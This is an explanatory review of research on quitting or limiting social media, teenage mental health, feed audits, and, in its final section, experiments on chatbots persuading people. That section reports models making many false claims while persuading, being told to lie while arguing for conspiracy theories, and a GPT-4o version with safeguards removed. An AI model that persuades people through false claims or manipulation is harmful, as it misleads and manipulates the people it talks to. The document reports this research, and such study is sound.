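Part of the disagreement comes from what the studies measured. Ferguson gave each study a single score, which could combine anxiety with self-esteem or loneliness. *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments*, a hostile but detailed critique by Shores of Academia, reports an average effect of 0.22 SD in the experiments that measured depression or anxiety and −0.03 SD in the others. The *Scientific Reports* team looked only at pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings and life satisfaction, so its results would not have shown a benefit confined to symptoms of depression.

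This explanation accounts for only some of the findings. Burnell and colleagues found almost the same benefit for positive measures, such as life satisfaction, as for negative ones, such as depressive symptoms. In the 2026 preprint, the largest effect was on wellbeing, and in the 2020 election experiment, happiness improved more than depression or anxiety did.

Duration matters too, at least for very short breaks. Ferguson's 27 studies include seven exposure studies, in which people typically looked at social media for a few minutes, and several in which people gave it up for a day. People who are used to checking Instagram may feel bored or cut off at first, and *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* describes earlier trials in which a break led to cravings, loneliness or lower life satisfaction. In *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions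 Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, Thrul, Devkota and colleagues (2025) removed the seven exposure studies and divided the rest by length. Breaks of less than a week made people worse off by 0.175 SD, and longer ones made them better off by 0.156 SD.

Zach Rausch and Jonathan Haidt had made a similar argument in *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*, published on After Babel. The simple average of the effects in ten experiments lasting two weeks or more was 0.20 SD. Jané objected that they had chosen the categories after seeing the data and had given small studies as much weight as large ones. With proper weights, the average effect was 0.18 SD, and its interval just included zero. When Jané treated length as a continuous variable, each extra week added only 0.001 SD to the effect.

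Thrul and colleagues, using nearly the same studies, found that the length of the break did matter, because they allowed the benefit to rise and then fall, with a peak at perhaps three weeks. A straight line fitted to that pattern can come out flat. But the fall depends heavily on one ten-week study with a slightly negative result, and only four studies lasted less than a week. Jané's data also contain at least one error, listing a 2018 trial by Melissa Hunt and colleagues as one week long when it lasted three. Correcting that would tilt the line upwards a little. It seems sensible to exclude one-day breaks from the average, but beyond a week the evidence is inconsistent. The 2026 preprint links longer trials to larger effects on depression, while Burnell and colleagues found no consistent pattern.

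Some of the dispute is about whether study results were recorded correctly. Ferguson recorded a study by Lepp and colleagues as strong evidence that social media benefits people. According to Shores of Academia, Lepp agreed that the results suggested the opposite, but Ferguson stood by the original reading. In *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health*, Ferguson (2026) still maintains that research has never consistently linked social media to poor mental health in young people.

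The people in these trials are also not typical of social media users. Burnell and colleagues' participants had an average age of 23, and 70 per cent were female. In the ten depression trials, the average age was 24 and 75 per cent were female. If young women gain most from leaving Instagram, as the exploratory result suggests, these trials would overstate the benefit for everyone else.

### Small studies and large ones

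Small studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published, which inflates the average effect in published studies. The ten-trial analysis checked for this with trim and fill, a method that estimates which results are missing and adds them back. It added one study, which lowered the effect from 0.28 to 0.25 SD. With only ten trials, this check can easily miss a problem.

Comparing large experiments with small ones gives more reason for doubt. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The effects ranged from 0.02 SD in a study of 151 people to 0.47 SD in a study of 140, with a weighted average of 0.11 SD. All the estimates from samples of more than 1,000, including the two from 2020, lie between about 0.04 and 0.09 SD. We would expect this pattern if the true average effect is small, estimates from small studies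 vary widely around it, and the more impressive results get more attention.

None of the pooled averages in the table can include the 2020 election experiment, because it had more participants than any of those analyses did in total. Adding it might not change them much. These analyses use a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study. Each study's weight is then

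weight = 1 / (variance of true effects between studies + the study's own sampling variance)

In Jané's reproduction, the variance between studies is 0.056. A study of 130 people has a sampling variance of about 0.031, so its weight is about 11. The Facebook experiment, which ended with 17,802 people, has a sampling variance of about 0.0002 and a weight of about 18. It therefore has only about one and a half times the weight of the smaller study, despite having 137 times as many people.

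This is reasonable if the studies measure different things, but then the average describes none of them very well. Jané estimates that the true effects in Ferguson's collection range from −0.41 to 0.59 SD, so an average near zero would not mean that leaving makes no difference to anyone. I expect the large experiments to be a better guide than any pooled figure for an adult deciding whether to leave Facebook for a month or so.

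### Asking people to cut down

Most people who worry about their social media use try to cut back rather than close their accounts. In Hunt and colleagues' 2018 trial, students limited Facebook, Snapchat and Instagram to ten minutes each per day for three weeks. They became less lonely, and those who started with high depression scores became less depressed.

Four new experiments by Abigail Bradley, Andrea Howard and colleagues at Carleton University in Canada did not reproduce this, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*. In the first three, 644 iPhone users under 30 spent three weeks either using social media as usual or trying to limit it, generally to 30 minutes a day. The groups did not differ meaningfully in depression, anxiety, loneliness or mood. Dolan (2026), in *Does limiting Instagram and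 TikTok actually improve mental health?*, notes that the researchers registered their plans in advance and took usage figures from the phones themselves.

Hardly anyone kept to the limit. Participants had been spending nearly three hours a day on social media, and those with a limit cut this by only about 12 to 29 minutes. Of the 346 who provided later data, only 10 per cent stayed under 30 minutes a day in at least one week. In a fourth experiment, with 229 people, the researchers raised the limit to an hour and sent daily reminders. More than half of those with the limit exceeded it on all 21 days, and wellbeing again did not improve.

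These experiments provide good evidence that telling young adults to use social media less does not help them, but they are poor evidence about the effects of actually using it less. If leaving a platform completely has a benefit of 0.06 SD, and the benefit is proportional to the time given up, cutting use by about a tenth would have a benefit of 0.006 SD, which no experiment of this size could detect. Dolan also points out that students in Hunt's early trials averaged only about an hour a day before the trials, so a 30-minute limit required a much smaller cut.

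Motivation may also matter. *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness* (Dolan, 2026) reports a trial in which a one-hour limit reduced loneliness among young adults who already had symptoms of depression and anxiety. They had more room to improve, and perhaps more reason to try. But in the 2020 election experiment, people who started out in a worse emotional state did not gain significantly more than others.

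### What these experiments can't settle

There is no placebo for leaving Instagram, so participants know whether they have left, and their expectations may affect their answers. Having everyone leave for at least a week, as in 2020, reduces this problem, but participants still knew whether they had been away for one week or six. The six-week group also earned $125 more, which might have improved some people's moods.

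Volunteers for these studies are unusual too. Fewer than 1 per cent of the people Meta invited in 2020 finished the experiment. Everyone who took part was willing to give up the platform for $25 a week, so the sample excludes the people who value it most. In the 2018 experiment, 39 per cent of recruits wanted $102 or more for four weeks, so they were left out of the comparison. Researchers can weight their samples by age, education or politics, but not by how much someone would miss the platform.

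Most of the evidence also comes from the United States and Western Europe. Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe*, plan to have people in 23 countries cut their use for two weeks, with a projected sample of more than 8,000.

Quitting social media alone also differs from quitting together, which is why the students in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiments would have paid for a collective exit. If being left out lowers people's moods, deactivation experiments understate the benefit of everyone quitting. They could also overstate it, because someone who quits alone can still hear the news from friends who stayed, and would lose that source if everyone quit.

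These experiments also cannot isolate the effect of the ranking algorithm, because leaving Facebook removes the advertisements, the arguments and other people's holiday photos as well as the ranking. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin found that Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 worsened students' mental health, even though it had no news feed at the time.

### From 0.06 SD to a million people

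A small average benefit can mean many fewer cases in a large population, by the same arithmetic that turns a small average harm into many extra ones. Suppose that scores on a depression questionnaire follow a bell curve and that 10 per cent of people score above the cut-off, which puts it 1.28 SD above the average. If everyone's score fell by 0.06 SD, only people who started at least 1.34 SD above the old average would still be above the cut-off. They make up 9.0 per cent of the population, so in a population of 100 million, about one million fewer people would score above the cut-off.

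The margin of error around the Facebook estimate is about 0.03 SD either way, which gives a range of roughly half a million to one and a half million people. Even the middle figure assumes that the effect on three questions about mood carries over to a symptom questionnaire, that the volunteers respond as everyone else would, and that the effect lasts and stays the same when millions of people leave at once. The people who cross the line would feel only slightly better, because they started just above it.

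The assumption that everyone improves equally matters most. Suppose instead that a tenth of the population improves by 0.6 SD and nobody else changes, which gives the same average:

| Who improves | Share above the cut-off afterwards | Fewer people above it, per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, by 0.06 SD | 9.0% | 1 million |
| A random tenth, by 0.6 SD | 9.3% | 700,000 |
| Only the tenth who started above the cut-off, by 0.6 SD | 3.0% | 7 million |
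| A tenth who all started below the cut-off, by 0.6 SD | 10.0% | None |

The 2026 preprint claims that a short-term reduction in social media use around the world could plausibly relieve 17.5 per cent of cases of depressive symptoms, compared with about 10 per cent in the calculation above. The preprint starts from an effect on depression of 0.22 SD, which comes mostly from trials of one to three weeks in people of college age. These trials did not test whether that number applies to a 50-year-old, or to anyone after a year.

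## Has social media damaged young people's mental health?

Most people in the deactivation experiments were adults, but the public argument is mostly about teenagers. Researchers on both sides accept that some teenagers come to serious harm on social media. They disagree about whether ordinary use makes teenagers in general more anxious or depressed, and whether social media helped cause the decline in young people's mental health that many Western countries recorded in the 2010s.

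### The case for large harm

In *Social media is harming adolescents*, a chapter of the annual World Happiness Report, Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue that social media is not safe for adolescents as a product. They also argue that its spread in the early 2010s contributed substantially to the rise in depression, anxiety and self-harm that followed, but accept that this is harder to prove. They say they are arguing for the prosecution, and ask readers to apply the standard of a civil trial, "more likely than not". They argue that millions of children will suffer if regulators wrongly conclude that social media is safe, whereas the opposite mistake would make children wait until 16 for an account.

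They offer seven lines of evidence. Three are testimony from young people, the adults around them, and the companies' own staff and documents. In a Pew Research Center survey, for instance, a quarter of American teenage girls said social media harms their mental health, and half said it harms their sleep. The other four are surveys taken at one time, studies that follow children over years, trials in which people cut their use, and natural experiments.

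Many of the harms Haidt and Rausch describe are specific events rather than changes in mood. In sextortion, someone threatens to publish sexual images of the victim unless the victim pays or sends more images. In 2022 Snapchat was receiving about 10,000 reports of sextortion a month, which a member of the company's safety team thought was a small fraction of the cases. Teenagers also encounter bullies, drug dealers and adults looking for sex on social media. Haidt and Rausch estimate that direct harms, in which they include lost sleep and compulsive use, affect more than ten million American adolescents a year.

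Haidt and Rausch estimate that 5.7 million American social media users aged 10 to 19 receive unwanted sexual advances each week. They base this on an internal survey in which 13 per cent of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had received such advances in the past week, and apply that rate to 39 million Americans. The correct product is 5.1 million, and the survey covered only one platform, a narrower age group and many countries. But even a tenth of that number would be about half a million children a week, and the finding doesn't depend on mood questionnaires.

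Their estimate for depression is much less certain. They take a benefit of 0.22 SD from pooled reduction trials, apply it to all young adults, and calculate that two weeks of reduced use would cut the share with probable clinical depression by about a third. The same calculation gives a cut of about 11 per cent if the benefit is 0.06 SD, as in the largest deactivation experiment. Haidt and Rausch think the trials probably understate the harm, because they test brief changes in people past puberty and miss what happens when a whole generation stops meeting in person. Both points could be true, but neither provides a number to replace 0.22 or 0.06.

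### What the sceptics dispute

The best-known sceptics disagree with each other about how much harm there might be. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and meta-analysis* (March 2026), Chris Ferguson says that the effects are so small they may be noise, and that restrictions could do more harm than good. Amy Orben, commenting on the same research, says that it strengthens the claim that social media might cause harm, and that action to protect children is necessary. She objects to treating associations as proof, because children who are already struggling may spend more time online.

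Candice Odgers argued more strongly for reverse causation in *Nature* in 2024. Haidt and Rausch quote her as saying that associations over time suggest that young people with existing problems use the platforms more, or differently, and not that the platforms cause depression.

*Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compares three American expert reports on the evidence, published in 2023 and 2024. The Surgeon General's office wanted policies to limit children's access further. The National Academies found that the research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescent health across the population, and cautioned against strict age limits. The American Psychological Association concluded that social media is neither inherently good nor inherently bad for young people. Together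 the reports cited 617 academic papers, but only four appeared in all three. Of the 355 papers mainly about social media, 59 used a method that could plausibly show cause and effect.

Differences between countries also complicate the claim that social media has damaged young people's mental health. *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026) compares young people's ratings of their lives in 2006–2010 with those in 2023–2025. The ratings fell, both in absolute terms and relative to adults, only in Western Europe and in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, taken as a group. Social media is about as common elsewhere, and Latin America has both heavy use and high youth wellbeing. Haidt and Rausch cite a different survey, in which the life satisfaction of 15-year-olds fell in 40 of 47 countries between 2015 and 2018. Both surveys may be right, since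 they cover different ages and years, but a rise in one and a fall in the other make it hard to identify a single worldwide trend.

In the survey of 15-year-olds, girls in Western Europe who used social media for more than seven hours a day rated their lives almost a full point lower, out of ten, than girls who used it for less than an hour. Outside Western Europe, the gap was about half as large for girls and essentially absent for boys. The heaviest users included more very satisfied teenagers as well as more very dissatisfied ones, which the averages conceal. Helliwell and colleagues conclude that heavy use is an important part of the explanation for falling youth wellbeing in some countries. Yet they report in their chapter on international trends that the stronger link between social media use and wellbeing in those countries does not account for the large drops in wellbeing. Among girls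 in Britain and Ireland, the gain in life satisfaction associated with a strong sense of belonging at school was four times as large as the gain associated with low rather than high social media use.

### Six hundred million ways to analyse a survey

In 2019 Orben and Przybylski tried to show how much the answer depends on researchers' choices. *Improving Transparency*, the version in Orben's thesis, uses two American surveys and one British one, with 355,358 adolescents in total. Researchers who use such data to test whether technology use is associated with unhappiness have to choose which questions measure wellbeing, which measure technology use, and whether to adjust for family circumstances. Orben counted 372 defensible combinations of these choices, called specifications, for the first survey, 40,966 for the second and about 604 million for the third.

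A specification-curve analysis runs every specification, or a large sample of them, and lines up the results in order, so a researcher can't report only a favourite result. Orben ran every specification for the American surveys and about 20,000 for the British one. The table gives the middle result in each case. A value of −0.035 means teenagers one SD above average in technology use had wellbeing about 0.035 SD below average.

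| Survey | Which specifications | Median association |
|---|---|---|
| Youth Risk and Behaviour Survey (US) | All | −0.035 |
| | Electronic devices only | −0.071 |
| Monitoring the Future (US) | All | −0.005 |
| | Social media only | −0.031 |
| Millennium Cohort Study (UK) | All | −0.032 |
| | Social media only | −0.056 |
| | Teenagers' own answers about wellbeing | −0.046 |
| | Parents' answers about wellbeing | About 0 |
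| | No adjustment for family and other factors | −0.068 |
| | With adjustment | −0.005 |

Technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in wellbeing, which Orben judged probably too small to justify a change in policy. Scientific American reported that in one of the surveys, bullying and smoking marijuana had much stronger links with poor mental health than technology use did.

Haidt and Rausch reply that the overall figures combine television with social media and boys with girls. They cite a re-analysis, which Haidt co-wrote, of the same three surveys. It reproduced the original results under the original settings, so the dispute isn't about a calculation error. It then separated social media from other screen use and girls from boys, stopped the longest questionnaires from dominating the results, and stopped adjusting for factors that social media might itself have changed.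 For girls, the median associations between social media use and poorer mental health then ranged from 0.11 to 0.24, stronger than the links between poorer mental health and obesity or hard drug use.

Looking at social media and girls separately is reasonable, because Haidt expects the harm there. Deciding what to adjust for is harder. Orben's adjustments included how close teenagers felt to their parents. If a girl falls out with her parents because she is always on her phone, adjusting for closeness removes part of the phone's harm from the result. But she may be on her phone because of trouble at home, and then the unadjusted result attributes the effects of that trouble to the phone. A survey taken once can't distinguish these cases, and in the British data adjusting changes the result from −0.068 to almost zero.

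Researchers disagree about whether the effects are "small" partly because they use different measures. Haidt and Rausch point to a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, in which those who used social media for five hours or more a day were about twice as likely to meet criteria for depression as those who used it for less than one. Ferguson prefers to report how much of the variation in symptoms use explains. Suppose use and symptoms both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.2, and a tenth of teenagers score above the cut-off for depression. Use then explains only 4 per cent of the variation in symptoms. But 13.5 per cent of teenagers one standard deviation above average in use score above the cut-off, against 6.5 per cent of those one standard deviation below, so if use is the cause, the heavier use doubles the risk.

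### Following children over time

In *Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development*, Teague, Somoray and colleagues (2026) pooled 153 studies that had followed children for between a day and 22 years. Orben and Ferguson were commenting on this review. Social media use correlated with depression at 0.09 (95 per cent interval 0.06 to 0.12), with self-injurious thoughts and behaviour at 0.11, with substance use at 0.14 and with later problematic internet use at 0.21. Ferguson's "barely 1% or less" fairly describes the depression result, since 0.09 squared is 0.8 per cent. By the calculation above, a correlation of 0.09 would mean that 11.6 per cent of heavier users and 8.4 per cent of lighter users scored above the cut-off.

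Teague and colleagues still found a link with depression when they kept only the good-quality studies. The link was also stronger at ages 12 to 15 than at ages 6 to 11, as we would expect if Haidt is right about puberty. They found few differences by sex, which fits his argument less well.

Measuring social media use before depression does not show that use causes depression. A boy who is unhappy at 12 may scroll a lot that year and still be unhappy at 13, in which case his scrolling predicts his later unhappiness without having caused it. Researchers can account for this by adjusting for how unhappy he was at the start, but only about a fifth of the results in the review were adjusted this way. The link was also strongest in studies that lasted a year or less. If harm built up over years of use, longer studies should find a stronger link, though children's habits change and long gaps between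 measurements make any effect harder to detect.

The link was clearly weaker when clinicians or research staff assessed the child's depression than when children described their own, perhaps because gloomy teenagers overestimate their time online.

*Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, a 2025 review on After Babel, the site where Haidt and Rausch publish, uses six studies to compare two hypotheses. Haidt's is that earlier social media use predicts later poor mental health, and Odgers's is that poor mental health predicts later use. Haidt and Rausch maintain that none of the three studies Odgers cited supports prediction only in the direction she proposes. They point to a large study of American children in which social media use rose before depression did. Another team, using the same data, found that earlier anxiety and depressive disorders did not predict later social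 media use. A study of screen time in younger children found prediction in both directions. These results are evidence against reverse causation as the whole explanation, but they don't rule out a third cause, such as bullying at school, that first sends a child online and later makes the child depressed.

### When Facebook and broadband arrived

Natural experiments can avoid both problems. Unhappiness may lead a girl to spend more time online, but it doesn't affect when her town gets fast internet. If mental health worsens where a technology arrives early and holds steady where it hasn't yet arrived, that is evidence that the technology contributed.

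Facebook opened to American colleges in stages, so Braghieri, Levy and Makarin could compare colleges that had just got it with colleges still waiting. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at the waiting colleges from the change at the colleges with Facebook. If a symptom score rose by 3 points at colleges with Facebook and by 1 point at those without, the estimated effect would be 2 points. Haidt and Rausch report that the study found symptoms of mental illness increased soon after Facebook reached a campus. The colleges could differ from each other, but their students' mental health had to be following the same trend before Facebook arrived. Facebook started at Harvard, so the estimate would be wrong if students at elite colleges became more anxious for another reason just as Facebook reached them. This is less likely to explain the result when many colleges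 join at different dates.

The broadband studies use a similar idea. According to Haidt and Rausch's summary, the arrival of fast internet worsened self-reported mental health in Germany, raised hospital diagnoses of mental disorders in Italy and increased mental health diagnoses among adolescents, especially girls, in Spain. In England it lowered adolescents' wellbeing, most of all among those who used social media for more than five hours a day. American studies found more suicides or suicidal behaviour. One chapter of *World Happiness Report 2026* compares 30 European countries and uses local internet speeds to isolate the effect of internet use. The estimated effect was strongly negative for people born from the late 1990s onwards, near zero for the middle-aged and slightly positive for the oldest group.

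Agreement across so many countries is unlikely to be chance. But broadband also brings games, pornography, late-night films and new jobs, so attributing its effects to social media means assuming that the rest made little difference. Haidt and Rausch found one study with the opposite result, in which the spread of broadband in the United States from 2000 to 2008 reduced suicides and improved mental health, apparently because local economies did better. Diagnoses may also rise because people read about symptoms online and go to a doctor.

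Even so, these studies are the best evidence that social media causes harm to young people's mental health. They are a weaker guide to the size of that harm today, because they cover Facebook's early years at colleges, before TikTok existed and when few people had smartphones. Facebook was a different product then, and its users were older than the teenagers who use social media now.

### What Instagram asked its users

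In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released thousands of internal documents. According to Haidt and Rausch, one study in six countries found that a third of teenage girls said Instagram made their body image issues worse, while 22 per cent said it improved their body image. A survey of 50,590 users in ten countries found that 37 per cent of teenage girls often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, compared with 26 per cent of all users. Two years later another former employee, Arturo Béjar, disclosed the survey of more than 200,000 users that produced the figure on sexual advances. It also found that 28 per cent of those aged 13 to 15 had witnessed bullying on Instagram within a week, and 13 per cent had seen violent, bloody or disturbing images.

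The answers to Béjar's questions are easier to trust. A 14-year-old knows whether a stranger has sent her a sexual message, though some will misremember which week it happened. To say whether Instagram has made her body image worse, she has to imagine her life without Instagram but with the same school, mirrors and magazines. She may be right, but researchers can't check that with a survey. Asking whether Instagram makes body image issues worse also makes little sense for a girl who has none, so it is hard to use the answers to estimate the share of all girls affected.

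The documents show that the company had reason to investigate. They include remarks by staff, one of whom called Instagram a drug and its makers "pushers". Such remarks are good evidence of what employees believed, which may matter a great deal in court. Their value as evidence of Instagram's effects on teenagers depends on the quality of the data the employees had seen.

### How much of the harm comes from recommendations?

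A stranger who blackmails a boy over Snapchat needs a way to contact him, not a ranked feed. Snapchat's "quick add" feature, a kind of recommendation, helped by connecting young people with adults they don't know. But better ranking of videos would do little about blackmail. Disappearing messages, which a consultant's report for Snap said can embolden bullies, have nothing to do with ranking. Ranking also can't explain the results from early Facebook, which had no news feed.

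Other evidence suggests that recommendations play a larger role. Helliwell and colleagues report that in Latin America, people who used platforms built for keeping in touch were happier, while heavy users of platforms with algorithmic feeds tended to be less happy. In Teague and colleagues' review, the correlation with depression was 0.05 for messaging and 0.09 for social media, though the uncertainty intervals overlap. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the algorithm, since Instagram also differs from a messaging app in its photographs, influencers and public like counts.

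Young adults' regret about a platform doesn't neatly match its reliance on recommendation algorithms either. In a poll of Americans aged 18 to 27 by Haidt and Rausch with the Harris Poll, 47 per cent wished TikTok had never existed and 50 per cent said the same of X. The figure was 15 per cent for YouTube, which also relies heavily on recommendations, and 43 per cent for Snapchat, which people use largely to message friends.

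Much of the research can't address the question. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski found that, of the 355 papers on social media cited in the American reports, 82 per cent studied social media or screen time in general. Four were about TikTok. They also note that every hour on a screen replaces an hour of something else, so a study that records only screen time can't separate the effect of scrolling from the effect of losing sleep, exercise or time with other people.

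An algorithm can harm teenagers by choosing videos so well that they stay up watching, so lost sleep and the algorithm aren't always rival explanations. In the Pew survey, 45 per cent of American teenagers said that social media reduced their sleep. A TikTok executive whom Haidt and Rausch quote said that children watch because the algorithm is good, and that this could keep them from sleeping, eating and making eye contact. To measure how much harm happens through lost sleep, researchers would have to give teenagers differently ranked feeds and record their sleep, but the feed experiments so far have recruited adults.

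Audits test the more specific claim that feeds steer children towards material about self-harm or eating disorders. Researchers open test accounts, have them behave like teenagers and record what the platform recommends. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) describes such an audit of Douyin and Kwai, two short-video apps. Its accounts copied habits that teenagers had reported in a survey, because platforms easily spot crude fakes and may treat them differently. The researchers looked for recommended videos that glamorised self-injury, promoted dangerous challenges or sexualised minors.

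An audit of this kind can prove that a platform will show harmful videos to an account that a 13-year-old could have opened, but how soon they appear depends on the audit's script. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) notes that lingering over a troubling video can be enough to bring up more of them, so an account programmed to linger on every sad video will be shown harmful ones sooner than most children would. When its researchers tried to repeat earlier audits of TikTok, the results reproduced poorly, and they warn that such findings soon go out of date. The number of minutes one test account takes to reach harmful videos is therefore a poor estimate of what a typical teenager sees. The paper also reports that most audits have examined search engines or YouTube, and that none had examined Instagram.

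Asking real users gets closer to that. *AutoLike* (2025), a paper on another method for auditing TikTok, cites a survey by Pruccoli and colleagues of 78 TikTok users at an Italian eating disorder centre for children and adolescents. Forty-three per cent said TikTok had shown them, unasked, videos promoting eating disorders as a way of life, and 59 per cent said TikTok had lowered their self-esteem. All 78 were patients, so the survey can't show whether the videos made anyone ill. A girl who already has an eating disorder may pause on such a video for longer than her friends would, which may lead the system to show her more.

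## Can someone deliberately use AI to change what people think and feel?

Political campaigns, advertisers and criminals deliberately try to change people's beliefs and feelings, whereas a recommender system can show harmful videos to a patient with an eating disorder without anyone intending it. A language model lets these groups hold thousands of persuasive conversations at once. In experiments, such conversations noticeably change people's opinions within minutes. Researchers know much less about whether anyone could use a chatbot to change a person's mood, let alone their mental health, over months.

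### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest test so far is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). It covered 19 language models, 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for one side, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, in points on the scale.

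Conversations lasting about nine minutes moved people by an average of 9.4 points across the versions tested. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more than the message did. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues then compared different ways of making a model more persuasive, and checked what each did to the accuracy of its claims.

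| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 | Higher, if post-training stays the same |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 | 12.5 points lower |
| Extra training for persuasion (open models) | +2.3 | 2.2 points lower |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | 16 points lower for the March 2025 GPT-4o |
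| Personalisation | +0.4 | – |

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size and differ in their post-training. The gap in persuasiveness between them is larger than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Extra training also made a small open model, the kind that can run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group that wanted a persuasive chatbot would therefore not need a large AI company's resources or permission.

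The researchers also gave the models eight different instructions, several based on psychological theories of persuasion. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values was less effective than that basic instruction. On average, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

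Many of those claims were wrong. A language model with web access rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate, and its ratings of a sample agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The most persuasive set-ups were less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive options would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who started out disagreeing. With that combination, the model made an average of 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, and 30 per cent of them were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

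The false claims look more like a side effect of producing so many claims so quickly than the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

Outside an experiment, a campaign would first have to get people to talk to its chatbot. Participants averaged seven turns when they needed only two to be paid, but they had already signed up for a survey. Suppose a campaign offered its chatbot to every voter, and 2 per cent had a full conversation and shifted by 10 points each. Average opinion among all voters would shift by 0.2 points, and less than 0.1 points of that would remain a month later. Getting people to talk would not be a problem for a chatbot they already use every day.

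### Does it help to know the person?

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was only slightly more persuasive when it personalised its arguments, adapting them to what it knew or inferred about each person, although this is a common fear. They gave models the participant's initial rating and the reasons for it, and in some versions also nine further facts, such as age, gender and party, and tried three ways of using this information. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points without it, and no single method added more than 1 point.

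Personalisation can help only if different arguments work best on different people. Suppose argument A moves everyone by 9 points and argument B moves everyone by 8. A persuader should then use A on everyone, whatever they know about each listener. Now suppose A moves half of them by 12 points and the other half by 6, while B does the reverse. Each argument averages 9, but giving each person the right one raises the average to 12. The small gain in the experiment suggests that political arguments are mostly like the first case.

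The conversations may also have made the extra data less useful, because even a model given no information about its listener at the start can respond to their objections. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, had suggested that personalisation might matter more in conversation than in single messages, but the larger experiment did not find this.

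Other studies had found more evidence that personalisation works. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had ChatGPT write marketing, political and health messages to suit readers' psychological traits, such as their personality or moral values. Messages that matched the reader had more influence on attitudes and intentions. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that people rated real political advertisements as more persuasive when the wording suited their personality. However, an advertisement that people rate as persuasive may not have changed their minds. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the studies' results may differ partly because researchers defined and carried out personalisation differently.

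The best-known result in favour of personalisation has become weaker. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people took part in short debates against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents knew the participant's age, politics and similar details. GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than a human without them in 64.4 per cent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. But isolating the effect of personalisation requires comparing GPT-4 with the details to GPT-4 without them. The researchers originally reported that this difference was significant too, but in September 2026 they corrected a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the details raised the odds of persuasion by 49 per cent, with a margin of error from a 3 per cent fall to a 128 per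 cent rise. With 12 conditions and about 75 people in each, the experiment was too small to show whether personalisation helped.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. Texts that GPT-4 tailored to each reader changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did. Training a small model on examples of persuasive writing increased its persuasive effect by 0.30 SD compared with the same model before that stage. Hackenburg and colleagues had found no clear benefit from similar training, so the benefit evidently depends on the details of the training.

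Personalisation can also go wrong. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments, with 658 and 642 American participants. Participants received a ten-cent bonus and saw six posts asking for donations to cancer charities. Some posts were generic, some suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religion, and some suited someone with the opposite profile. For example, an older, religious, right-wing man might see a post written for a young, left-wing woman with no religion.

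In the first study, the matching posts raised no more than the generic ones, and the mismatched posts raised less. In the second, matching posts received 13.7 per cent of the bonus on average, generic ones 11.1 per cent and mismatched ones 11.0 per cent. Mismatched posts therefore raised about as much as generic ones there, but readers still found the AI's mismatched posts less persuasive and liked them less. The bonus was only ten cents, so the gap between matching and generic posts was about a quarter of a cent. Real targeting errors would usually be milder than the complete reversal tested here. Still, anyone who infers people's traits from their online behaviour will get many of them wrong, and each error can cancel some of the gain from the correct guesses.

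None of these experiments gave a model the kind of information about a person that a friend has. After a year of evening conversations about someone's marriage and fears, a chatbot has far more to draw on than their age and political party. We can infer little from these results about what a persuader could do with that information.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

Information-heavy conversations can also make people less well informed. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model. The researchers had told the model to argue for or against the theory, and in most versions allowed it to lie. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to the researchers' automated fact-check. Participants rated their belief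 in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
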